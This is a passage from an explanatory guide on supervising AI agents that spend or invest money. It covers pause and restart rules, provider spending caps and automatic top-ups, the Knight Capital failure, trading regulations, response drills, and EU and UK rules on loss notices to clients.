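| Pause at once | $150 | About $46 of normal purchases wait until morning |

When the fault is real, pausing at once saves $1,650 compared with continuing. If only 9% of alerts point to a real fault, as in an earlier example, pausing is still the better default as long as an unnecessary pause costs less than about $163 (0.09 × $1,650 / 0.91). Printer supplies can usually wait until 8 a.m., so an unnecessary pause would probably take up a few minutes of the office manager's time.

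The choice between pausing and slowing is closer. Pausing saves only $165 more than slowing on a real fault, so at the same precision it is worthwhile only if a wrongful pause costs at most $16 more than a wrongful slowdown. For the purchasing agent, slowing first and pausing after half an hour is a good compromise. It costs $15 more than an immediate pause and gives someone a chance to explain a legitimate purchase.

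Other agents need a different default. If an agent rents the computers that run an online shop, a pause might close the shop and lose the firm $200 an hour, or $1,100 by 8 a.m. An immediate pause would then be better than letting the agent continue only if more than 40% of alerts were real. The firm would do better to slow the agent and pay someone to be on call.

Pausing an agent may not stop all the charges it has started. The machines that the DN42 agent rented would have kept incurring hourly charges even if the agent had stopped. The firm needs a list of rented machines and subscriptions that notes which ones it can safely shut down.

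### Who may restart the agent

The agent should never restart itself. The office manager can restart it after finding the cause and checking the last few payments. If the pause interrupted a purchase, the agent may have paid without recording it, in which case it will buy the same thing again after the restart. Keeping the $30-an-hour limit for the first few hours after the restart reduces the damage if the office manager has misjudged the cause.

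An agent blocked by a monthly cap can start spending again when the cap resets, without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits reset at the start of each month, and Google Cloud pauses a service only for the rest of the budget period. If a cap blocks a faulty agent on 30 June, the agent may regain access on 1 July and spend another $7,500 in 25 hours. When a cap takes effect, someone should also pause the agent.

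Raising a cap, like raising a threshold, needs a second person. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes this arrangement for Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. When spending reaches the limit, Claude stops and tells the requester, who can ask an administrator to raise the limit.

An emergency sometimes requires a higher limit. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* suggests recording an employee's old limit before raising it, tying the increase to an open incident, and restoring the old limit when the incident closes.

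### Stopping an agent that invests

Pausing the trading agent leaves its investments in place, so someone has to decide what to do with them. Suppose the account has fallen from $100,000 to $80,000, of which $60,000 is in shares and $20,000 is in cash. The portfolio manager can hold the shares, sell them, or hedge them by taking a second position that should gain if the shares lose value.

One possible hedge is to borrow and sell $60,000 of a fund that follows the whole market. If the market falls, the manager can buy the fund back for less. The table ignores trading costs and assumes that the agent's shares normally move in line with the market.

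| Choice | Market and shares fall 10% | Only the agent's shares fall 10% | Market and shares rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Lose $6,000 | Lose $6,000 | Gain $6,000 |
| Hedge | About even | Lose $6,000 | About even |
| Sell | No change | No change | No change |

The hedge protects against a general market fall but not against bad news about the companies the agent chose. It is also a new position with its own costs and risks, so only the portfolio manager should open it. Selling protects against both but may mean accepting a poor price.

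Whether the manager sells should depend on what caused the loss. If a fault made the agent buy shares that the client never agreed to, the manager has a strong reason to sell them. If the agent followed the agreed strategy and the market fell, selling would change the client's investment plan, so the client should have a say. The client and the firm can agree beforehand on a loss at which the manager must sell.

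For an account without borrowed money, holding the positions until the manager answers is usually a reasonable default. If the account still varies by 1% a day, its value will typically move about $800 up or down during a day's wait. With ten times leverage, it could move about $8,000, and the broker might sell the positions without asking. An account like that needs a deputy who can decide within minutes, or an automatic rule for reducing positions.

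The rule must also cover orders the agent has placed but the market hasn't yet carried out. An old buy order could go through after the agent stops and increase the client's exposure. Cancelling every order isn't always safe, because some may be instructions to sell if the price falls further. The software should cancel orders that would increase exposure and leave the protective ones for the manager to review.

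### What providers' settings do

Settings with similar names can have different effects. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that spend alerts send a notification but don't stop requests. A customer who enters a monthly limit must also turn on "Enforce a hard limit" to make OpenAI reject requests above it. Even then, enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can go slightly over the limit.

Older advice about these settings may be wrong. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a description of an earlier project budget that sent alerts but never blocked requests. A firm that set up its limits some time ago should check whether they block requests or only send alerts.

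Anthropic caps monthly spending for most customers who use its models through software. Its *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. Customers can move to a higher tier as they use the service more, so a firm relying on the $1,000 cap may later find that its cap is $200,000. Google's *Billing* lists similar tiers, starting with a $250 cap for new paying customers. A firm is safer setting its own lower limit.

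That limit also has to cover the type of work the agent does. Anthropic lets firms divide their account into workspaces with separate limits. Sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, might not count towards a limit on the default workspace or stop when it is reached, but the organisation-wide limit does cover them.

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that a project's spending cap takes effect after about ten minutes and that the customer pays for any spending above the cap. If an agent wasted $800 a minute, as the accounting agent in the earlier case did, those ten minutes would cost $8,000.

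Google Cloud's newer spending caps block one service in one project. They use estimated costs before credits, so a promotional credit can't hide the cost of a fault. Nambi describes a separate alert for unusual daily spending, which lists the three charges that contributed most to the increase. This is useful to an overseer, but the alert doesn't block anything.

AWS offers a policy tool that can enforce an agent's budget limits at the gateway between the agent and the other software it uses. AWS also recommends a cost review before anyone gives an agent an expensive new tool or model. AWS Budgets, its general budgeting tool, can send an alert or take an action, such as removing permissions or stopping certain rented machines, either automatically or after a person approves it. But its cost figures arrive too late to stop an agent caught in a fast loop.

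The following table compares the main controls.

| Setting | What happens at the set amount | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification | Doesn't block |
| OpenAI hard limit | Rejects requests | Can go slightly over |
| Anthropic organisation limit | Rejects requests | Covers managed agents |
| Google cap on Gemini projects | Stops further spending | About ten minutes late |
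| Google Cloud spending cap | Pauses one service in one project | Within minutes for AI services |
| AWS Budgets action | Removes permissions or stops some machines | Uses figures that are usually 8–12 hours old |

Some spending over the limit is hard to avoid because a provider doesn't know a request's exact price until the model has answered. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* explains that its system checks the limit before a request and calculates the cost afterwards, so the last request can push spending over the limit. The excess is small for one user, but if 50 agents each had a $2 request in progress, it could reach $100.

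A cap also needs a rule for when the spending records are unavailable. Anthropic offers companies a gateway that passes employees' requests to a model and limits what each person can spend. If the gateway can't reach its database within two seconds, it lets requests through by default. A company can choose to block them instead, which prevents unmeasured spending but stops everyone's work during a database fault. Blocking is usually the better choice for an unattended agent.

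An agent may also mistake a spending cap for a temporary limit on the number of requests. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, the error has the same general type as the one for a request limit, but retrying will fail until access resumes. The agent's software should check the detailed error code and notify the overseer instead of continuing to retry.

These providers' limits don't cover what the purchasing agent buys elsewhere with a card, so the firm needs a separate limit on the card.

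### How automatic top-ups undo a cap

Prepaid credit caps an agent's spending only if automatic top-ups are off. Top-ups charge the customer's card whenever the balance gets low, so the agent can keep spending after the original credit is gone.

According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, automatic top-ups are on by default when a customer first buys credit. The customer can turn them off or set a monthly limit on them, but the limit doesn't apply to existing credit or manual purchases. Use may continue briefly after the credit runs out, leaving a negative balance that OpenAI deducts from the next purchase.

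Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes a similar system, except that customers have to turn on automatic top-ups. A separate spend limit still applies. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, paid use beyond the allowance on personal plans continues until the customer reaches the monthly spend limit, or until the credit runs out if top-ups are off.

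If a firm puts $500 into an account, that is the most an agent can lose only while automatic top-ups are off. In that case, a fault that starts at 2 a.m. and spends $300 an hour uses up the credit by 3:40. If the account instead tops up to $500 whenever the balance falls to $100, the same fault costs $1,800 by 8 a.m., and the card has paid for four $400 top-ups. A monthly top-up limit of $400 would stop the agent at about 5 a.m., after it had spent $900.

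Mint reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. His account bought credit in $1,000 steps without asking him again, and he didn't have the spending limits that much of his staff had. Each automatic top-up should at least trigger an alert, since it often means that the agent is spending faster than planned.

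### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, remained on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, but didn't retest the function.

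In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that setting on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders even after the customers had all the shares they wanted.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure.

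When trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders that would exceed it. The monitoring tool didn't send alerts or display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

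Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the software kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight still had these positions after the orders stopped, and it lost more than $460 million on them. It also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

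Only an automatic block could have stopped the orders near the $2 million limit, because at the average pace the positions would have grown by that much in about a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. But people could still have prevented much of the damage. If staff had disconnected the system after ten minutes, Knight would have avoided more than three quarters of the positions, assuming they built up evenly. A firm that runs agents should tell its staff to pause the agents before looking for the cause.

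### Rules for automated trading

The market access rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers and dealers with direct access to US markets. The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, cover investment firms whose software decides details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. A firm that trades through an AI agent in the EU would probably have to meet these standards. The table gives the main requirements of the US rule and the EU standards as adopted in 2017.

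| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU technical standards |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Block orders above set credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong or duplicated | Block orders outside set prices, values or volumes, and limit the number of messages sent |
| Alerts | Give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor trading in real time and send alerts within five seconds of the event |
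| Cancelling orders | No specific requirement for an emergency control | Be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately |
| Testing | Review the controls at least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | Assess the systems every year, including a stress test at twice the highest recent volume |

Both sets of rules require automatic limits that act before an order reaches the market, rather than relying on alerts alone. Knight lacked such limits. The US rule doesn't mention an emergency button, but the SEC still criticised Knight for having no adequate procedure for incidents.

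The EU standards also require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk control team to monitor it. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee switches it on again. The firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible, which would have shortened the search for the cause at Knight.

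These rules don't apply to an agent that buys printer supplies, but its owner can still copy the limit on repetition. If the software had paused after five payments for the same file, the fault behind the 30 identical purchases in the model alert would have cost $25.

The chief executive's certification does not guarantee that a firm's controls work. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the failure. It mistakenly said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the reviews it was based on had not covered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. A firm learns more about its controls by causing a fault in a safe test than by certifying them.

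### Rehearsing the response

A drill tests the whole chain, from the alert to the control that stops the agent. The firm adds invented payments to a copy of the spending records, lets the monitoring program find them, and times each step. Staff shouldn't know the timing in advance, as with planted test alerts, and at least one drill should take place at night. The firm leaves the automatic pause out of the drill so that it can time how people respond.

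An invented drill for the purchasing agent might go like this:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 a.m. | The program alerts the office manager | 0 |
| 2:45 a.m. | Nobody has answered, so the program calls the director | 15 |
| 2:52 a.m. | The director confirms receipt | 22 |
| 3:14 a.m. | The director finds the pause control and uses it | 44 |
| 3:20 a.m. | The payment system refuses a test purchase | 50 |

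The response took 50 minutes, and the director spent 22 of them looking for the control. Putting a pause button in the alert would remove most of that delay and save up to $110 on a $300-an-hour fault. The test purchase is an important last step because payments can continue even when the button shows that they have been paused.

The firm should use its slow drill results to set thresholds. If the slowest drill took 3 hours and 20 minutes and the figures are 5 minutes old, the earlier formula gives a monthly threshold of $7,500 − $300 × 3.42, or about $6,475, down from $6,875 with the 2-hour response assumed before.

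A few drills won't reveal the worst case. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next response will be slower than all of the previous n is 1/(n + 1). After five drills that is one in six, so the firm should allow more time than the slowest drill took. It should also repeat the drill when it changes the contact list, the payment system or the agent's tools.

For the trading agent, the firm can replay prices from a past crash in a practice account. The portfolio manager and a deputy each decide whether to hold, hedge or sell, and then compare their reasons. If they disagree because the client's instructions are vague, the firm can ask the client before real money is at risk.

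After each drill, a second person should check that the test data is gone and that the real alerts and caps are working before the agent starts again. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

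## Reporting losses to the owner: what financial disclosure rules show

The trading agent's portfolio manager can act on a loss, but the money belongs to the client, who might not hear about the loss until the next quarterly statement unless the firm reports it sooner. Regulators have had to decide how large a loss a firm must report to its client, and how quickly. The EU rule closest to a loss alert is Article 62 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which sets out detailed duties for investment firms under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services.

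The first paragraph of Article 62, as reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, requires firms that manage portfolios for clients to tell a client when the portfolio's overall value falls 10% below its value at the start of the reporting period, and again at each further multiple of 10%. The firm must do so by the end of the business day on which the portfolio passes the threshold, or by the end of the next business day if that happens on a weekend or holiday.

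An EU firm that let an agent manage a client's money would probably owe the client these notices, just as it would if a person chose the investments. A customer who connects a personal agent to a brokerage account probably wouldn't get them, because the broker isn't managing the portfolio.

### How the 10% rule works in practice

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has answered firms' questions about the details, which anyone designing a loss alert also has to settle.

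ESMA (2016) told firms that they can value each portfolio once a day instead of tracking it all day. In its example, a firm values every portfolio at 6 a.m. and closes at 5 p.m., which leaves 11 hours to contact clients. ESMA notes that firms that value portfolios once a day also avoid sending several reports when markets are volatile.

The client may still wait much longer than 11 hours. If the account's loss passes 10% at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the firm finds out at 6 a.m. on Wednesday and may tell the client as late as 5 p.m. that day, 31 hours after the fall. If the loss has shrunk to 9% by Wednesday morning, the client gets no notice.

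The firm has to leave out any cash the client has added since the period began, according to another ESMA answer that Better Regulation reproduces. The firm and the client also can't agree on a higher threshold, such as 15%, according to ESMA (2017), but that answer doesn't rule out extra notices at smaller losses.

A portfolio may fall past the same threshold several times. ESMA's *Reporting on the depreciation* (2018) says the firm needs to report each threshold only once per reporting period. In its example, a portfolio starts at €100,000 and falls to €90,000, which the firm must report. The portfolio then recovers to €92,000 and falls to €89,000, and the firm doesn't have to report again.

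The table applies these answers to the trading agent's account over a hypothetical quarter. On 10 August the client adds $15,000, which stays in cash.

| Date (2026) | Account value | Value without the deposit | Change since the start of the period | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | $100,000 | $100,000 | – | – |
| 14 July | $89,500 | $89,500 | −10.5% | Yes, for 10% |
| 27 July | $93,000 | $93,000 | −7% | No |
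| 5 August | $88,000 | $88,000 | −12% | No, already reported |
| 10 August | $103,000 | $88,000 | −12% | No |
| 20 August | $94,500 | $79,500 | −20.5% | Yes, for 20% |
| 30 September | $96,000 | $81,000 | −19% | No |
| 1 October | $96,000 | New period: deposit now counts | – | – |
| 6 October | $87,000 | – | −9.4% | No |

On 10 August the account is worth more than it was on 1 July, although the investments have lost 12%. The 20% notice goes out on 20 August only because the loss calculation excludes the deposit.

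The new quarter causes a different problem. By 6 October the client has paid in $115,000 and has $87,000 left, a loss of $28,000. But the program now measures losses from $96,000, so the latest fall doesn't reach 10% and the client gets no notice. Paul Young, who worked for a network that supports financial advisers, raised this objection around the time the rule took effect. International Adviser quotes his example of a portfolio that falls 9% on 31 December and another 9% on 1 January, a loss of about 17% in two days for which no notice is due.

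Reporting each threshold only once can also hide a new loss. Suppose the account recovers from its first 10% loss, climbs to $105,000 and then falls to $88,000 in the same quarter. The firm has already sent the 10% notice, so it doesn't have to send another for this 16% drawdown. A re-arm level would have allowed a second notice. A portfolio manager who wants to give the client a fair picture should add to each notice the change since the client first invested and the drawdown from the account's highest value.

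### A separate rule for leveraged products

The second paragraph of Article 62 covers firms that hold a retail client's account, even if they don't manage it. It applies when the account contains leveraged products, or investments on which the client could owe more than the purchase price. ESMA (2016) counts a product as leveraged if it can magnify the investor's exposure to an underlying risk.

Here the firm measures each product separately against its original cost, so the baseline doesn't reset every quarter. Suppose a client has $9,000 in ordinary shares and $1,000 in a certificate that moves five times as much as a share index. If the index falls 2% in a day, the certificate loses about 10%, or $100. The firm must tell the client, even though the loss is only 1% of the account. ESMA (2017) explains that the client can agree to a combined measure instead, such as the value of the whole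 portfolio. In this example, no notice would then be due.

This paragraph matters more than the first for people who run their own agents, because a broker that never gives advice may still have to send a notice when a customer's agent buys a leveraged product that then loses value.

A firm can meet this duty without the client noticing. The ombudsman of France's markets regulator, the AMF, describes such a case in *Alert in the event of a 10% fall* (2022). A client, Mr X, lost money on leveraged certificates and complained that his investment firm hadn't warned him of the fall. He said that, if warned, he would have sold earlier, at a better price and with better tax treatment.

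The firm first replied that it had no duty to warn Mr X because he traded often, could check prices on his phone, and had received a document telling him to watch them. The ombudsman rejected this, finding that the firm had to send him a personal alert at each 10% step even though he could check prices himself.

The firm then searched its records and found that it had been sending the alerts all along, under the title "Leverage effect -10%". It had sent them to the same email address Mr X used to write to the ombudsman, and the system had marked each one as sent. The ombudsman concluded that Mr X had received them, said it was up to him to check his email, and rejected his claim.

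The "sent" status was enough to protect the firm. But the staff who answered the complaint didn't know at first that it sent these alerts, so they were unlikely to have followed up with clients who ignored them. If a loss calls for a decision from the client, the portfolio manager should ask for a reply and phone the client if none comes.

### Britain reduces the rule, then drops it

Britain kept its own version of Article 62 after leaving the EU. In March 2020, when markets were volatile because of the coronavirus, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relaxed it. The FCA's *10% depreciation notifications* sets out the terms for firms that managed retail clients' portfolios. The FCA would not act against a firm that sent only one notice per reporting period, provided that the firm:

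- told the client that it might not send another if the portfolio fell by a further 10% or more;
- directed the client to general updates that put the fall in context;
- reminded the client how to check the portfolio's value and how to contact the firm.

The added context was an improvement, since the original rule requires firms to report only the loss itself. Limiting the notices to one is harder to defend, because it kept the notice for a 10% fall, which a healthy account like the trading agent's often has by chance, and let firms skip the notices for the rarer and more serious falls of 20% and 30%. If the aim was fewer messages, dropping the first notice and keeping the later ones would have been better.

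The FCA extended the relief until the end of 2022 while the Treasury reviewed the rule. The Treasury then revoked Article 62 through the *Markets in Financial Instruments (Investor Reporting) (Amendment) Regulations 2022* (2022), a change the FCA expected to take effect in January 2023. A copy of the requirement remained in the FCA's own rulebook for Article 3 firms, most of them financial advisers under a lighter set of rules. The FCA removed that copy through *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025), effective 23 October 2025.

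Advisers had complained for years that the notices created needless paperwork and unsettled investors, according to Financial Planning Today. The complaint about paperwork is plausible, but complaints from the firms that had to send the notices aren't enough to show whether the notices did clients more harm than good.

### The rule in the EU today

The rule still applies in the EU, but to fewer clients. ESMA (2017) confirmed that firms had to send portfolio notices to professional clients, such as pension funds and large companies, as well as to retail clients. A 2021 amendment to MiFID II removed the underlying reporting duty for professional clients unless they ask for the reports.

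More changes may follow from the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of EU laws meant to encourage people to invest. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in December 2025. In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expects final votes in the last quarter of 2026, publication by January 2027 and application from July 2029.

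Under the request, ESMA is also due to advise by 1 October 2027 on whether to simplify the rules on periodic reports to clients, and on which parts of Regulation 2017/565 to amend or repeal. Article 62 is part of that regulation, so ESMA could recommend changing or deleting it, but it has not announced a plan to do so. The disclosure changes that ESMA listed in March 2026 include fewer quarterly statements for clients who can see their investments online, but not fewer loss notices.

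### Arguments for and against the notices

In 2025, ESMA asked investors' groups and firms about the loss notices. Its *Report on Call for Evidence On the retail investor journey* (2026) summarises the replies. Consumer associations said clients need to know about material losses, but accepted that the notices could be more helpful. They suggested changing the threshold or explaining how the market had moved.

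Firms, trade associations and ESMA's stakeholder advisory group generally thought the notices unhelpful and suggested deleting the requirement. They argued that a notice may cause panic and impulsive decisions, and that a 10% fall is exceptional in a cautious portfolio but can be expected from time to time in an adventurous long-term one. Some derivatives move by more than 10% so often that clients get a warning almost every day.

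An Irish Times columnist argues against the rule in *Regulators’ 10% drop notification rule is reckless* (2022). The columnist kept getting automated emails about falling investments and couldn't turn them off. With an investment horizon of at least 20 years, the columnist didn't want to act on the emails, but thought they might push other investors into trading too often. However, the email the columnist describes reported a 10% fall in a single holding since its purchase. Article 62 requires notices about single holdings only for leveraged products and similar investments, so the broker may have been sending more notices than the law required.

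The wealth manager 7IM made a milder prediction when the rule was new, telling Portfolio Adviser that the notices wouldn't make professional investors think short-term but might alarm some private ones.

The best argument for a compulsory notice is that the firm has a reason to delay bad news. A client who hears about a loss may withdraw the money, costing the firm its fee. Credit Suisse's business staff were similarly reluctant to press Archegos for collateral because they feared losing the client. If firms could choose when to report, the clients with the worst managers might hear last. This supports requiring some notice, but not necessarily at a 10% loss for every client.

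If the rule has to stay, its critics would let clients opt in or out, or would adapt the threshold to the client. ESMA mentions linking the threshold to a benchmark, such as a share index, so that a notice goes out only when the portfolio does worse than the market. This would prevent many notices that reflect only a general market fall.

But an alert based on a benchmark would miss large losses when the whole market falls. If the account falls 30% and the index falls 31%, the client isn't told, even if the money was meant to pay for a house next month. The portfolio manager should report the loss in dollars or per cent whatever the market did, and include the index's change for comparison.

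Opting out is more reasonable for a client who has thought about it in advance, like the columnist. A sensible default would let such clients raise the first step to 20% or 30% but not switch off the notices entirely. EU firms can't currently offer this for managed portfolios.

### How investors react to messages

In research on other messages to investors, most results suggest that the messages make people trade more. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment for the FCA with 9,140 people in Britain. Each participant received 10,000 pounds of experimental money, worth 50p in real money, and divided it among six companies' shares and three funds. They could then trade for five minutes or earn money by copying out short codes.

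Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, and each trade after the first allocation cost 2% of its value. The best strategy was therefore to invest everything at the start and stop trading. Participants in the control group still made 13.6 trades on average. Another group saw a pop-up message every 15 seconds about recent price movements, such as a company's gains, with a question about whether it was time to buy or sell. Participants in this group made 1.5 more trades on average, or 11% more.

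The messages also shifted trading towards the riskiest shares, which made up 36% of trades in the control group and 3.5 percentage points more among people who saw the messages. But their portfolios were not significantly riskier than the control group's by the end, and their trading earnings weren't significantly different.

The experiment was quite different from a quarterly loss notice. Twenty pop-ups in five minutes, with 50p at stake, may provoke trades that a single letter about a real loss would not. The messages also included direct questions about buying and selling, which a loss notice doesn't need.

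Real trading records support this. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Attention triggers and investors’ risk-taking*, used records from a broker that sent customers standard push messages about stocks. They compared the change in customers' trading after a message with the change among similar trades without one. Trades that followed a message had leverage 19 percentage points higher on average. Gathergood and colleagues add that the messages covered large price changes and the dates of company earnings reports, and that the effect was largest for younger, male and less experienced investors.

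Gathergood and colleagues also summarise two studies of price alerts. In one, Moss found that notifying Robinhood customers of 5% price moves, up or down, increased their trading by 25% immediately afterwards. In the other, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican told participants when an asset's price had risen or fallen three times in a row, although past changes did not predict future ones. Some participants rightly ignored the messages. Others expected the price to reverse, so they bought after falls and sold after rises. Buying after a fall was a mistake in that setting, but it is the opposite of the panic selling that critics of Article 62 fear.

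An owner's response to a loss notice may depend more on the chance to act than on the notice itself. People often take too little risk when they see their results frequently, a pattern economists call myopic loss aversion. In two large studies, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, varied how often people saw their results and how often they could change their investments. How often they could make changes accounted for most of the difference in risk-taking. If this holds outside the laboratory, a loss notice with a "sell now" button is more likely to cause hasty sales than the same notice without one.

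The overseer's alert needs a pause button, but the client's notice should give the portfolio manager's phone number so that the client can ask about the loss before deciding to sell.

None of these studies tests mandatory loss notices, and a direct test is hard to find, although the data for one should exist. A researcher could compare clients whose portfolios fell by 10.1%, and who therefore got a notice, with clients whose portfolios fell by 9.9% and who didn't. The two groups should be almost identical in other ways, so any difference in sales over the next few days would probably come from the notice. A researcher could also compare British clients, who stopped receiving some notices in 2020, with EU clients, who kept getting them. *Playing the market*, a later FCA paper on trading apps, links individual investors' trading records across several platforms, and either study would need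 data of this kind.

Until someone does this, we can only guess whether loss notices protect clients or cause panic. Based on the evidence on push messages, clients would probably react in some way, but we don't know whether they would sell, buy more or call their adviser.

### Three other disclosure rules

Other financial rules require a report when something passes a set level or a specified event occurs. Large US hedge funds must send the SEC an urgent report on Form PF after an extreme loss. Investors who build a large stake in a listed company must disclose it, and US companies must report important events on Form 8-K. The table compares these rules with Article 62. The Form PF row describes the loss report as the SEC adopted it in 2023, and the shareholding row gives the EU's minimum rules.

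| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Repeat rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 62, managed portfolios | 10% below the value at the start of the period, then each further 10% | End of the business day | The client | Once per threshold in each period |
| Form PF loss report | Loss of at least 20% of the fund's value within ten business days | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours | The SEC, in confidence | Again if a later ten-day period brings another such loss |
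| EU shareholding notice | Share of votes reaches or crosses 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% or 75% | Four trading days | The company, which then informs the public | Every crossing, up or down |
| Form 8-K | A listed event, such as bankruptcy or a material cyberattack | Usually four business days | The public | Each new event |

Form PF measures losses over a moving ten-day window, while Article 62 measures them from a fixed baseline, so each can miss losses that the other would detect. A fund that lost 1.9% every business day would lose about 70% of its value in 63 business days without ever having to file Form PF's urgent report, because it would never lose 20% within ten days. Article 62's fixed baseline would catch this within a week or two. But a moving window doesn't restart on 1 January, so with a 10% threshold it would catch the two 9% falls in Young's example. An owner who wants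 to hear about both kinds of loss needs both measures.

Unlike ESMA's approach, the shareholding rule requires a report for each repeated crossing. An investor whose stake moves from 5.1% to 4.9% and back has to report twice, because other shareholders need to know the current position. Under Article 62, the client in the worked example learned on 14 July that the account was down more than 10%, but nobody had to tell the client when the loss shrank to 7% two weeks later. A short message about the recovery might keep the client from selling based on outdated information. It should be sent only once the loss has shrunk to the re-arm level.

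Form 8-K is a useful model for agent alerts because it doesn't depend on the size of a loss. Suppose a fault makes the trading agent buy shares that the client has forbidden, and the account loses 2% before the portfolio manager sells them. A 10% loss threshold would miss this, but the client has a better reason to hear about it than about an ordinary 10% market fall. The firm should agree with the client on a list of events to report regardless of the loss, such as trades outside the agreed strategy, a failure of the monitoring system or a change to the agent's limits.

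### Where the comparison with agents fails

These rules are a good guide to what an owner should be told, but their deadlines are a poor guide to how quickly an overseer should be told. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates AI agents that trade for retail investors. Each agent makes a decision every 240 seconds, a delay the researchers measured in an existing trading system. At that pace, an agent could make about 97 decisions in a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day before an end-of-day notice was due. The simulation's safeguards are automatic. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sudden price fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. Another stops any agent whose loss, based on the broker's prices, passes 3% of its maximum position.

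The recipients also have different powers. The overseer can pause the agent at once. The trading agent's client can usually withdraw money or change the instructions, but only through the firm. The SEC doesn't run the hedge funds that report to it, and a shareholder who reads a Form 8-K can sell the shares but can't stop whatever went wrong at the company. They all receive the report after the event, so it is useful for later decisions, such as whether to leave the money where it is.

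So the firm should alert the overseer first and report to the owner afterwards, once somebody has stopped any fault and can explain it. By the end of the business day is a reasonable deadline for the second message. For the loss on 14 July, the portfolio manager might write to the client:

> At 6 a.m. today your account was worth $89,500, which is 10.5% below both its 1 July value and its highest value. An index of similar shares has fallen 9% since 1 July. We have checked the agent's trades. They all followed the strategy you agreed, and we have not found a fault. You don't need to decide anything today. If your plans for this money have changed, you can call me before 5 p.m. today or at any time tomorrow.

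The purchasing agent's firm can divide the messages in the same way. The office manager needs the alert about a fast loop within minutes, while the director, who is responsible for the firm's money, can read about the cost at the end of the day. When one person is both overseer and owner, as with a customer's own brokerage agent, a single urgent alert has to both warn of the problem and report the loss. A less urgent summary can follow once the agent has stopped.

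Other people trade on public disclosures, which doesn't happen with a private alert. *The Buffett Effect* (2026) compared trading after well-known investment funds disclosed their purchases and sales with trading in stocks that other funds had disclosed. After disclosed purchases, retail investors made about 15% more trades on the day of the disclosure and the next day, and 6.5% more over the following two weeks, though the two-week figure is less certain. After disclosed sales, they made about 10% more trades at first. Other investors reacted less.

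Loss notices, unlike alerts about printer supplies, might move the market if a broker sends them to thousands of clients whose agents hold the same shares. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. Each simulated investor holds 300 shares, so 400 clients who sold everything after the same notice would have that effect. The simulation represents a thinly traded stock and doesn't estimate how many clients would react. In a heavily traded stock, 400 small sales would have little effect on the price. Still, a broker with many similar accounts should estimate what would happen if a tenth of the recipients sold at once. Sending the notices in batches would spread out the sales, but the first clients notified could sell at a better price than the last.
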